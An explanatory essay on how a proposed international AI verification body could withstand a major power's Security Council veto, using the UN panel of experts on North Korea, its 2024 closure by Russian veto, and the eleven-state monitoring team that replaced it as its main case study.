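# How an international AI verification body could survive a major power's veto

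## What a veto can do to a monitoring body

An international verification body gathers and assesses evidence on whether states keep a rule they have agreed to. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities to check that governments are not secretly building weapons. Researchers have proposed similar bodies to check that states keep to agreed limits on how they develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but no AI body with inspection powers exists today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" in April 2026. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still left practical arrangements between the two countries to further research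 and testing. Any claim about how an AI body would fare against a hostile great power is therefore an inference from other fields.

Verification bodies depend on states for their legal existence, staff, money and access to the sites they inspect. Powerful states have used that dependence to weaken several of these bodies and close a few. Their most direct tool is the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

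### How the Security Council votes

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes with no permanent member voting against, so France alone can defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support. An abstention does not block a decision, so a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain.

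The UN's founders gave the great powers a veto to get them to join. *Living with the Veto* (2026), from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, let any member of its council block action and never had the United States as a member. Permanent members cast 320 vetoes between the UN's founding and the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union and then Russia, 94 by the United States and 21 by China. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 47 from 2015 to 2024 compared with 36 in the twenty-five years before that. Removing the veto would take a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members, so anyone designing a new body has to assume the veto will remain.

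The Charter's one limit on the veto is that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. Council members have mostly ignored this rule since the 1950s, and it does not cover coercive measures such as sanctions. A permanent member can therefore lawfully vote on whether investigators should keep examining sanctions breaches in which it is involved.

### Why an expiry date matters

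Article 29 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council create whatever subsidiary organs it needs. These include panels of experts, small teams that investigate breaches of a sanctions regime and report to a committee of all fifteen Council members. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, counted nine such panels in June 2024. Their members are consultants, usually on one-year contracts, who cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. The Council's mandate for a panel sets what it may do, how large it is and how long it lasts, usually a year. Creating a panel and renewing it are both substantive decisions, so a permanent member can veto either one.

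A permanent member can therefore end a panel by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, without having to win a vote to abolish it. In 2023, Russia proposed dissolving the panel on Mali. When that proposal failed, Russia vetoed the renewal of the whole Mali sanctions regime, which also ended the panel. In 2024, it closed the panel on North Korea by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

An annual mandate lets one hostile permanent member end a panel, but an open-ended mandate would let one friendly permanent member keep it running, so a body is not fragile simply because the Council created it. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that a resolution with no end date generally stays in force until the Council passes another one to end it, and any permanent member can veto that second resolution. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto". The United States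 used it after the 1991 Gulf War to stop the Council from loosening sanctions on Iraq.

On Galbraith's account, the Council writes in expiry dates partly because a reluctant permanent member is more willing to let a resolution through if it knows the resolution will lapse. But the expiry date also allows a permanent member to end the panel later by vetoing its renewal. Galbraith adds that people who want their mandate renewed have good reason to pay attention to each permanent member's concerns. The annual vote can therefore shape a panel's work even in years when nobody threatens a veto.

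### Bodies outside the Council

One way around the problem is a body created by its own treaty or statute, which does not need the Council's permission to exist. Examples are the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and has 193 member states. A single government can leave the OPCW but cannot vote to dissolve it for the rest. Galbraith notes that treaties typically allow a state to withdraw but give it no right to end the treaty for everyone else.

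That protection is limited, because the state that leaves may be the one the treaty was meant to restrain, as it always is in a treaty between two parties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of New START, the agreement under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range nuclear forces. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could use the treaty's inspections to confirm that the other was doing so.

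A plurilateral body is formed by a limited group of willing states outside any universal organisation. States that stay out have no say in it and so cannot block it by vote, but it has no right to inspect them. An informal arrangement rests on a political understanding rather than a binding treaty. Governments can quickly set one up or leave it.

These categories overlap, since "plurilateral" describes who belongs and "treaty-based" describes the legal basis. A small group of states could sign a binding treaty or only issue a joint statement. Plurilateral groups can also differ in how they make decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, is plurilateral and informal, and the Security Council has no control over it. But it works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues record accusations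 that Russia used that rule to block updates to the control lists. A consensus rule gives every member a veto, so a group that adopted one for its AI inspectors would recreate the Council's problem on a smaller scale, with more than five states able to block decisions.

### Detecting, naming and enforcing

People often use "enforcing" an AI agreement to cover three different jobs. Detection means establishing that somebody broke the rule, attribution means naming who did it, and enforcement itself means stopping the breach or penalizing the culprit. A veto does not threaten all three equally.

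The IAEA can detect violations but has no authority to punish them. If its board concludes that a state is breaking its obligations, the board can report the matter to the Security Council, and any sanctions come from the Council or from individual governments. Detecting a nuclear violation often also identifies who is responsible, because a hidden enrichment plant is on some state's territory. After a chemical attack in a civil war, however, a laboratory can confirm which nerve agent was used without establishing who released it.

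Panels of experts detect sanctions violations and name the violators. In March 2000 the panel on Angola publicly accused many sanctions-breakers, from private companies to sitting heads of state. Kapoor gives a later example from 2012, when the UN's experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that Rwanda was violating the arms embargo there. The United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union then suspended aid to Rwanda. They needed no further vote in the Council, so a veto could not have stopped them. The experts could not bind any state, but their report gave governments enough evidence to act on their own.

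A permanent member can always block enforcement by the Security Council, however the monitoring body is designed. A veto does far more damage if it stops evidence from being gathered at all, because other states then lose the grounds on which they might have acted. Proposals for AI already rely on states to impose penalties themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an agency modelled on the IAEA and concedes that penalties such as export controls would fall outside the agency's mandate and depend on coordinated action by states. It therefore seems unrealistic to expect an AI body to punish the United States or China. A more useful test is whether it could keep detecting breaches and naming those responsible after one of those states had turned against it.

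### Six ways to block

The formal veto is one case of something broader. Blocking power is any means, formal or not, by which one state can stop a body's work, and six kinds recur:

- Ending the mandate: a permanent member votes against renewal, and the body closes on the date already written into its resolution.
- Diluting findings: a state leans on investigators to soften a claim, which a specialist consulted by Kapoor called "common", or delays the report that contains it.
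- Refusing access: a government turns inspectors away or ignores their letters, as happened with about 40% of the requests that the North Korea panel sent to UN members, by its own account in 2016.
- Withholding money: most panels draw on the UN's regular budget, which member states fund, so a large contributor that pays late or not at all can shrink the work without casting a vote.
- Blocking appointments: any Council member can object to a proposed expert without giving a reason, and some have held up appointments indefinitely.
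- Withdrawing: a state leaves the agreement, as the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and the remaining parties have to decide whether the bargain still holds.

Only the first of these requires a permanent seat, and only in the form it takes at the Security Council. The other five can also affect treaty-based bodies, so a treaty alone is not enough protection. A state's standing still makes a large difference. Rwanda, which had no seat on the Council at the time, objected strongly to the 2012 findings but could not prevent their publication. According to Kapoor's interviewee, the objections that block a panel candidate usually come from one of the five permanent members.

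Some of these powers allow the body to keep operating. A state that screens the staff and edits the reports may prefer to keep the body open, because a compliant inspectorate is more useful to it than none. This outcome is called capture, which means that a state or company controls the staff, agenda or findings of a body that is meant to check it. Capture is harder to detect than a veto because it doesn't require a public vote.

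### What an AI body would watch

Most proposals start from compute, the chips and processing used to train or run AI. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things that states might want to check about one another.

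Scher and Thiergart consider three verification goals. The first is to establish where the AI chips are. The second is to establish whether a known set of chips is being used for a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. An agreement could cap the size of such a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The third is to confirm that a government's report of how its model performed in a safety test is authentic, and that the model tested is the one in use. They chose these goals to illustrate the range of checking methods and do not claim that the three make up an ideal treaty. A real treaty might also have to cover what happens after the main training run, or how developers run finished models.

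Technical work on these questions tends to leave the politics aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates an agreement's rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical means of checking. It covers only the last of these and explicitly excludes friction over sovereignty. That scope is reasonable, but an inspection method is of little use if the inspected state can expel the inspectors.

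If a state refused access, an AI inspectorate would probably lose more of its ability to monitor than one looking for missile silos would. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes what a state can learn on its own, through satellites and intelligence, from what it can learn only if the other side takes part. Outside observation can reveal the broad outlines of a rival's investment in chips and power supply, but it cannot reliably reveal what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, with the monitored state's cooperation.

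The states best placed to refuse are also the ones that matter most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China 15%. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the narrower measure of compute used to train leading models and finds, in a chart updated to August 2026, that the two countries account for nearly all of the estimated total. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so inspectors would also have to ask for entry to corporate property, and a company, as well as a state, could capture the body.

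An agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of what there is to inspect. If they joined, an AI panel under the Security Council would mainly inspect two of the five states that can veto its mandate. Sanctions panels, by contrast, have mostly investigated weaker states and armed groups, and permanent members have stepped in to protect a partner or to keep their own dealings out of a report.

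However, Washington and Beijing would each have the most to gain from inspecting the other, and a state that ends inspections at home can expect to lose them abroad. New START relied on this kind of exchange. It took effect in 2011, and the United States did not formally accuse Russia of violating it until January 2023. The exchange lasted while both sides valued what they were learning, and it broke down over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty's terms.

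## The UN panel on North Korea, 2009 to 2024

The UN's panel of experts on North Korea lacked the mutual interest that sustained New START. It investigated a third country and whoever traded with it, so a permanent member could close it without losing any information about a rival. The panel still lasted almost fifteen years, and for most of that time China and Russia limited what it could publish but left it in place.

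### How the panel worked

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. Diplomats call the committee that oversees them the 1718 committee, after the resolution that set it up. North Korea tested a second bomb in May 2009. The next month, in Resolution 1874, the Council asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a panel of up to seven experts, for one year at first, to work under the committee's direction. The Council later raised the number to eight and renewed the panel's mandate every year through 2023.

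The experts investigated breaches of the sanctions and recommended ways for states to apply the sanctions better. Former members told NK News that the panel could never visit North Korea (DPRK) and that North Korean diplomats did not even acknowledge its letters (*How the UN Panel of Experts on the DPRK compares*).

Many of the panel's investigations began with a tip from a government's intelligence service, edited to protect the source. Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from 2021 to 2023, describes the next steps in *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), published by 38 North, a website that tracks North Korea. The experts looked for independent evidence to confirm the tip, then gave the people, companies and states involved a chance to reply before publication. Penton-Voak says none of them replied helpfully during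 his two years as coordinator.

Panel members were supposed to act independently of their governments. But this panel, unusually, always included a national of each of the five permanent members, along with experts from Japan and South Korea, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, an International Crisis Group analysis by Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024).

The panel normally wrote a midterm and a final report each year, and the 1718 committee discussed both before they reached the full Council. The panel and the committee each worked by consensus. According to Penton-Voak, the panel could publish nothing unless all the experts agreed, and a single government on the committee could hold a report back. A permanent member therefore had two chances to stop a finding without vetoing the panel's mandate.

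The experts had more freedom to gather evidence than to publish it. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, told NK News that the coordinator could send a government a letter of inquiry without every colleague's approval. On the separate panel for Iran, a single member could block such a letter, which greatly restricted that panel's investigations. The North Korea panel's practice later came under pressure.

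### Blocking without a veto

China held up the panel's first final report for about six months. The experts dated it 12 May 2010, and the Council's president circulated it on 5 November (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2010). A *Washington Post* story quoted by the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) blamed China for the delay. The report alleged that North Korea might have passed missile and nuclear technology to Syria, Iran and Burma.

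In early 2011 China told other Council members that it would block a special report on North Korea's nuclear breaches. Diplomats found this odd because a Chinese expert had helped prepare the report, as Charbonneau reported in *China blocks U.N. report on N.Korea nuclear breaches*. That May, according to UN diplomats, the Chinese expert refused to sign another report. This report, which leaked almost at once, described banned missile technology passing between North Korea and Iran through a neighbouring country that the panel did not name but the diplomats identified as China. Beijing replied that the document did not represent the position of the Council or its committee, as DefenceTalk reported in *China downplays UN nuclear report*.

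A year later, China let the panel publish its 2012 report on schedule. North Korea had paraded new missiles on heavy vehicles that came from a Chinese state-owned company. Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade, learned that China had approved the report on condition that it did not mention the export. He wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *China and the POE DPRK Report* (2012) that the published version includes a picture of one of the vehicles without identifying China as the source, and that the panel promised only to examine the matter further.

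Hibbs adds that most of the objections to that year's draft did not come from China. He also sets out the Chinese side of the case: the declared buyer was North Korea's forestry ministry, the vehicles were not on any Chinese list of sanctioned goods, and the exporter had advertised the sale on its website. Hibbs doubts that such vehicles could be used to haul timber. People could reasonably disagree about whether China had knowingly helped the missile programme, but readers could not follow that disagreement from the report.

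In 2018 Russia and then the United States blocked the panel's midterm report. Russia stopped its release on 30 August, and the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told reporters this was because Russia disagreed with parts of it. According to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* (2018), the report described a massive increase in illegal transfers of petroleum between ships at sea. By mid-September a section on violations by Russia and other countries had changed. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressuring the experts, and the United States blocked the altered version.

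Nebenzia did not deny asking for changes. According to Euronews (2018), he said that the panel had ignored Russia's view and that "we insisted on having our position reflected in the document". At the end of October, Council members had still not agreed to publish the report, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). If Haley's account is right, Russia was objecting to the findings and the United States to censorship. Both objections kept the report from the rest of the UN.

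Governments also tried to influence the experts directly. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told Wit (2024), in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, that states pressed panel members to follow national positions, and that experts on loan from their own governments found this hardest to resist. By her account, the United States started a mild form of capture towards the end of her time on the panel, when it tried to bring in someone who had represented it on the 1718 committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who answered directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries did the same.

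Relations on the panel got worse. In 2021 the Chinese expert attached dissenting footnotes to a report, which Green and colleagues call highly unusual. In 2023 China insisted that the panel could not survive unless its British coordinator went, according to George Lopez, who had served on it that year and spoke to the US Institute of Peace for USIP's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*

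The coordinator was Penton-Voak. After he left, he accused two colleagues of consistently misusing the consensus rule and called the panel's next report "fundamentally diluted", in remarks quoted in Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*. He had just lost his post in this dispute, so he was hardly a neutral witness. But Kleine-Ahlbrandt, who left four years before him, also describes reports that grew shorter and more diluted under pressure from governments.

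Penton-Voak writes that governments also grew less willing to share intelligence with the panel once its Russian and Chinese experts had stopped it from using the best of what it received. An AI body that relied on tips from national intelligence services would probably run the same risk.

### Did hostile experts improve the findings?

Having Chinese and Russian experts on the panel had some advantage. An expert who expects a claim to embarrass his government will look hard for its weak points, and a claim that survives that scrutiny is difficult to dismiss as Western propaganda. Green and colleagues report that the Chinese and Russian members routinely questioned their colleagues' evidence, and that most states accepted the panel's work as broadly impartial and reliable. Outside experts valued that status from the start. One told the *Washington Post* in 2010 that formal release of the panel's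 findings would put the UN's authority behind allegations that Western intelligence agencies had already made.

Former members give this argument some support. Kleine-Ahlbrandt thinks government pressure reduced how much the panel could report but did not lower the quality of what remained. The experts moved some contested material into annexes, which she thinks are often the most interesting part of the reports.

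Penton-Voak gives Russia and China much less credit. He says that the panel did its own corroboration and that the two governments never supplied the information it requested. He would choose investigators for their skills, regardless of nationality. In *Russian veto points to 'grim future' for North Korea sanctions enforcement*, Smith cites an anonymous former senior member who said that the panel's final report barely mentioned China, North Korea's largest trading partner. Such an omission could make a report misleading even if every sentence in it were well supported.

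A panel can let a sceptical member dispute a finding without giving that member the power to suppress it. The Chinese expert's footnotes in 2021 showed other governments exactly what he disputed, while the finding stayed in the published report. An AI panel would have a strong reason to include American and Chinese specialists, since those two countries have most of the relevant expertise. It could allow them to publish dissents but not to remove findings. Their governments could still put pressure on other panel members in private, but they would lose the easiest way to suppress evidence.

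### The veto of March 2024

Russia at first continued to support the panel after invading Ukraine in February 2022. Russia and China both voted to renew the panel's mandate that March. They vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022 but still voted to renew the mandate again in March 2023. Davenport (2024) notes in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that Russia raised concerns at the second renewal and tried to narrow the panel's work.

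By then the panel had started to report on Russia's dealings. Lopez traces the trouble to a spring 2023 report, in which a short passage and a photograph covered rail traffic between Russia and North Korea that the panel linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian private military force. North Korean ammunition then began reaching Russia in large quantities, although UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export any arms. According to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Open Source Centre, a British research group, later estimated that sanctioned Russian ships had carried between eight and eleven million rounds since mid-2023.

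The panel's last report, published on 7 March 2024, was 615 pages long. Its annexes describe how a Russian cargo ship, the Angara, moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia. On 12 September 2023 it delivered 300 of them to a Russian naval facility, and the panel published information suggesting that trains then took the cargo to a military depot near the Ukrainian front. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) describes the evidence as just short of proof, because nobody had shown directly that the containers held weapons. If Penton-Voak describes the consensus rule correctly, the panel published this material by consensus with a Russian member, so pressure inside the panel was evidently no longer enough to protect Moscow.

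When negotiations over the renewal opened that month, Russia proposed, without threatening a veto, that the Council should also have to renew the sanctions themselves every year. The sanctions have no end date, so the United States, France or Britain could keep them in force by vetoing any resolution to lift them. Under the proposal, Russia could have ended them alone by vetoing a renewal. The United States rejected it. Green and colleagues thought the proposal looked designed to fail, though Council members hoped at first that it was an opening bid.

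The United States, Japan and South Korea offered concessions, partly in the hope that China would restrain Russia. The draft put to the vote would have kept the panel's midterm report confidential, leaving one public report a year. It also tied the renewal to a wider discussion of sanctions, according to *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee Panel*, a statement by Malta's ambassador (Frazier, 2024). She said most members would have preferred a simple extension but accepted the weaker text as a compromise.

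On 28 March, thirteen members voted for the draft, Russia voted against it and China abstained. China had supported the idea of yearly renewal for the sanctions, but its diplomats said they lacked the leverage to stop a Russian veto.

Russia argued that more than a decade of sanctions had not changed North Korea's nuclear policy and had caused a humanitarian disaster. Nebenzia told the Council that the West was trying to "strangle" the country with measures that had lost touch with reality. On this view, a yearly vote would only have made the Council reconsider a failing policy. Russia's foreign ministry later said the West was to blame for the panel's end because it had rejected the yearly vote, and called the panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's enemies, as NK News reported in *Russia calls sanctions panel an 'obedient tool' of North Korea's foes*.

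In a speech quoted by Newsday (2024), Nebenzia also accused the panel's experts of reprinting biased information and analysing "newspaper headlines and poor quality photos". His deputy called the charge that Russia was hiding its own arms purchases "unfounded insinuations".

Some of this was fair. Penton-Voak concedes that the panel relied on Western information, but insists that it checked what it received. The panel was not simply a Western instrument, though, and in 2019 it annoyed the United States by criticising the obstacles that aid groups faced in getting exemptions from the sanctions. Kleine-Ahlbrandt, who wrote that criticism, says the committee's exemption process became much faster afterwards. Russia's humanitarian complaint is a reason to loosen the sanctions or review them every year, but a poor reason to leave them all in force and dismiss the people who had documented their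 side effects. The timing suggests that the arms trade was Moscow's main motive, though this is an inference.

### What ended and what stayed

The panel stopped work on 30 April 2024. The sanctions remained in force, and every UN member is still legally required to apply them. The 1718 committee also remained, and it kept its power to grant humanitarian exemptions and collect evidence from other sources.

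Within the UN, the panel's reports had already lost most of their effect. Penton-Voak writes that since 2017 the committee had taken no concrete action on any of the panel's recommendations about implementing the sanctions. Outside the UN, customs services relied on the reports to tighten export controls, and banks and insurers checked their customers against the ships, companies and account holders named in them.

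The panel's reports could have an effect without action by the Council. In 2017 the panel reported that SWIFT, the Belgium-based service through which banks exchange payment messages, was still serving North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions. Kleine-Ahlbrandt, who led the investigation, recalls that SWIFT had privately refused to stop. After the report attracted press attention, SWIFT cut the banks off, and Belgium withdrew its permission for SWIFT to take fees from them.

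Governments with their own intelligence on North Korea probably lost little when the reports stopped. Penton-Voak says the panel had been the only way for most other UN members to understand in detail what the sanctions required of them. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a separate monitoring team in October 2024.

The committee could in theory have taken over some of the panel's work. Green and colleagues suggested that the committee's chair might ask governments, researchers and UN agencies for evidence. But the committee decides by consensus, so Russia or China could block even an invitation to a speaker.

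By 2026 the committee, which had already lost its investigators, also had no chair. Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees and working groups, and the North Korea post was still empty when Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) was published. The dispute covered all of these posts, so it was not aimed at North Korea in particular. In 2025, members had not settled the appointments until May. When the committee has no chair, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency is responsible for the regular 90-day briefing on the committee's work. China held the presidency in May 2026.

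### Mali, Sudan and the wider pattern

Russia had ended the panel on Mali about seven months before the North Korea vote. That panel, too, had reported on the Wagner Group, which was operating in Mali. After the North Korea veto, the United States and four allies alleged that Russia had closed both panels because of its growing military ties with the two governments (Japan's UN mission, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024).

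The North Korea sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force after the panel monitoring them ended, whereas Mali's sanctions ended along with their panel. Creating the rule and the inspectors in separate legal instruments can therefore keep the rule in force if the inspectors are lost, though a rule without inspectors is much easier to break in secret.

Russia has not vetoed every panel it dislikes. It criticised the panel on Sudan but abstained when the mandate came up for renewal. In *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*, Nebenzia said he trusted a new set of experts to return to high standards. The nine panels that Kapoor counted were all still at work after the two closures.

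Holding back individual reports has been more common than closing a panel outright, which made the North Korea panel's closure rare. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Release of Iran Report* describes Russia blocking the Iran panel's report on arms shipments to Syria, and mentions that China similarly blocked reports on Sudan and North Korea.

Both closures came after the experts had begun to document the military activities of the state that cast the veto, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. The North Korea panel began doing this only towards the end of its existence, but an AI panel under the Council would report on permanent members from its first year.

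### Evasion after the panel closed

The most detailed figures on what followed come from a June 2026 study by the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, and Data Desk, a British research firm. They used satellite images to count large ships at five North Korean ports, and the total rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025. At Nampo, the main port for coal, the count rose from 554 to more than 3,000, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Ship-tracking data also showed sanctioned vessels making 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019.

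The UN has banned North Korean coal exports since 2017. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea still exported about 1.5 million tons in 2025, according to a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2026). The Citizens' Alliance calls that a bare minimum, because fewer than forty full bulk carriers could move it.

The Citizens' Alliance and Data Desk allege that the trade has accelerated since Russia's veto. They may be right, but the comparison between 2019 and 2025 is not enough to prove it. The panel was still operating for more than four of the years in between, and the increase could have happened in 2022 or 2023, before the veto. The count also includes every large cargo ship, whatever it was carrying, and may include a ship more than once if it stayed in port.

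Some of the extra traffic may have been legal. Trade between China and North Korea passed its pre-pandemic level in December 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026). Coal is hard to trace. Russia is allowed to ship its own coal through the North Korean port of Rason, and 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025) could not determine from satellite images whose coal was on the pier. North Korea also seems to have been labelling its coal as Russian to sell it.

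North Korea also evaded sanctions on a large scale while the panel was monitoring them. In its last report, the panel found that North Korea had probably imported two or three times its annual limit of petroleum by September 2023, breaking the cap for the sixth year running. *Russia's veto on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea* (Howell, 2024) describes North Korean tankers collecting oil products in Russia's far east in March 2024, before the panel closed.

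Russia's change of policy is the hardest factor to separate from the effect of the panel's closure. Once Russia wanted North Korean shells, it had reason both to trade more with North Korea and to shut down the panel reporting on that trade. Evasion could have grown just as fast if the panel had stayed open. A better test would compare the same ports month by month before and after April 2024, counting coal separately from other cargo. It would still have to account for what Russia was buying and selling.

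## The eleven-state team that replaced the panel

On 16 October 2024, less than six months after the UN panel stopped work, eleven governments announced that they would monitor the North Korea sanctions themselves. The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada) joined South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands to form the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its three-paragraph founding statement gives the team the task of publishing information on breaches of the Security Council's sanctions, and sets no end date. The Council never voted to create the team, so Russia and China cannot veto its renewal, and neither country has a seat on it.

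### How the team works

The team is a plurilateral body based on a political declaration, so any member can leave at any time. Its steering committee first met in Washington on 19 February 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025). Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the team consists of officials from the eleven states and invited other countries to join. At the end of October 2026, it still had eleven members.

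Neither the founding statement nor the one from the Washington meeting contains a rule on who approves a report or what happens when members disagree. The eleven governments release each report jointly, so each can presumably object before publication. If so, the team has a consensus rule like the panel's, but its members are all allies. Security Council Report has suggested that members could make the team more credible by explaining how it operates.

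Most of the evidence comes from the members' own governments, and the reports often credit a claim to "an MSMT participating state" without naming the state. The team also uses material from public sources and campaign groups and, for its report on cyber theft, from companies such as Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Like the UN panel, the team says it checks what governments supply against other sources, but readers cannot repeat the check when a figure comes from one unnamed government.

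This method suits a country that outsiders can watch without its consent. Satellites can photograph North Korean ports, and many cryptocurrency payments appear on public ledgers. AI developers leave no public record of what their chips compute, so a similar team for AI would probably learn much less from outside.

The members sent their first report to the Security Council on the day they published it, and the UN circulated it as a Council document five days later. The panel's first final report had taken months to be circulated. Circulation does not mean the Council endorses a document, however, and the eleven states wrote in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025) that their team "does not replace the Panel".

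### Russia's arms trade

MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, came out on 29 May 2025 and covers January 2024 to April 2025. According to member governments, North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related equipment since September 2023. In 2024, it sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and up to nine million rounds of ammunition. It also deployed over 11,000 troops late that year and more than 3,000 others in early 2025. In return, Russia supplied air defence and jamming equipment, along with data on how the North Korean missiles had performed.

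The UN panel had stopped just short of calling such cargo weapons, but the team called it that. The team also accused Russia of closing the panel to escape scrutiny of its own conduct, which a panel with a Russian member and a consensus rule could hardly have published.

Some of these findings are well supported. Russia and North Korea both acknowledged the troop deployment in April 2025, a month before the report appeared. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines weapons recovered from battlefields, found Korean characters on some missile parts in Ukraine. One missile had components stamped "113", which may stand for 2024 in the North Korean calendar.

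The ammunition figure is weaker because it comes from one unnamed government and covers less than a year. The Open Source Centre, working from public information, had estimated between 4.2 and 5.8 million rounds from August 2023 to March 2025. The two counts may not include the same types of ammunition. The team printed both, which was fair, but did not explain why they were so far apart.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and Chinese banks

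MSMT's second report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (22 October 2025), estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least \$1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least \$1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A single theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for \$1.4 billion of the 2025 figure.

The report also covers North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities and send their pay home. The team found these IT workers in at least eight countries, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China. It found that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks, and named Chinese traders who had turned stolen cryptocurrency into cash. A former member of the UN panel had complained that the panel's last report barely mentioned China.

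Members had given China most of this information in 2024, including the identities of people working on its territory, so they evidently tried private diplomacy first. They still showed some tact in the published text, whose eleven recommendations do not mention China or its banks.

The team was gentler with companies. It said it would not assess how well particular firms guarded against North Korean customers, or blame those firms. The firms it thanked for evidence included Upwork, an online freelance marketplace of the kind the IT workers use. The team may have held back in exchange for the companies' help, though it does not say so. An AI body that depended on developers for its data could face pressure to make a similar deal.

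### Workers abroad

MSMT published its third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, on 16 September 2026. The Security Council had ordered every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 of them are still abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned North Korea \$450 million to \$800 million in 2025. The government takes 80–90% of their wages.

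The team estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia. It accuses the Russian government of using a visa scheme to disguise labourers as students, and reports that some of these labourers build military drones in factories at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Both countries it accuses are permanent members of the Council.

The upper estimate for the total is almost three times the lower one, mostly because of uncertainty about China. The team published the full range, but press reports did not always convey the uncertainty. Greig (2026), for example, gave the total as about 100,000 in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*.

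### Warning the accused

Before publishing the labour report, the team notified 35 governments, nearly all of those it planned to name, about North Korean workers on their territory and gave them a chance to respond. That is about twice the number of countries where the team believes workers remain, probably because the report also lists countries that hosted them in the past.

The team included a government's reply if it contained new and substantive information or described action against the practice. It also offered possible praise in a later report or event to countries that could show they had investigated or had sent workers home.

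In July 2026, Laos answered an inquiry about the IT workers in the previous report. Greig reports that Laos confirmed that 19 of the people named had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, which supports part of the team's finding, and said that all of them had left by 2025. Laos also denied that several of the companies on the team's list existed, a claim other governments can check.

The UN panel had also invited replies before publication. Replies matter more for the team, because it has no Russian or Chinese members to object. But the team alone decides which replies are substantive, and it may leave out a government's simple denial. The Chinese expert on the UN panel could at least put his dissent in the footnotes himself.

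An AI body could go further and print every reply in full. It would need to separate notice of a finding from notice of an inspection. Warning a government about a finding does little harm once investigators have the evidence, but warning it before they arrive could give it time to move chips or stop a training run.

### Who acted on the findings

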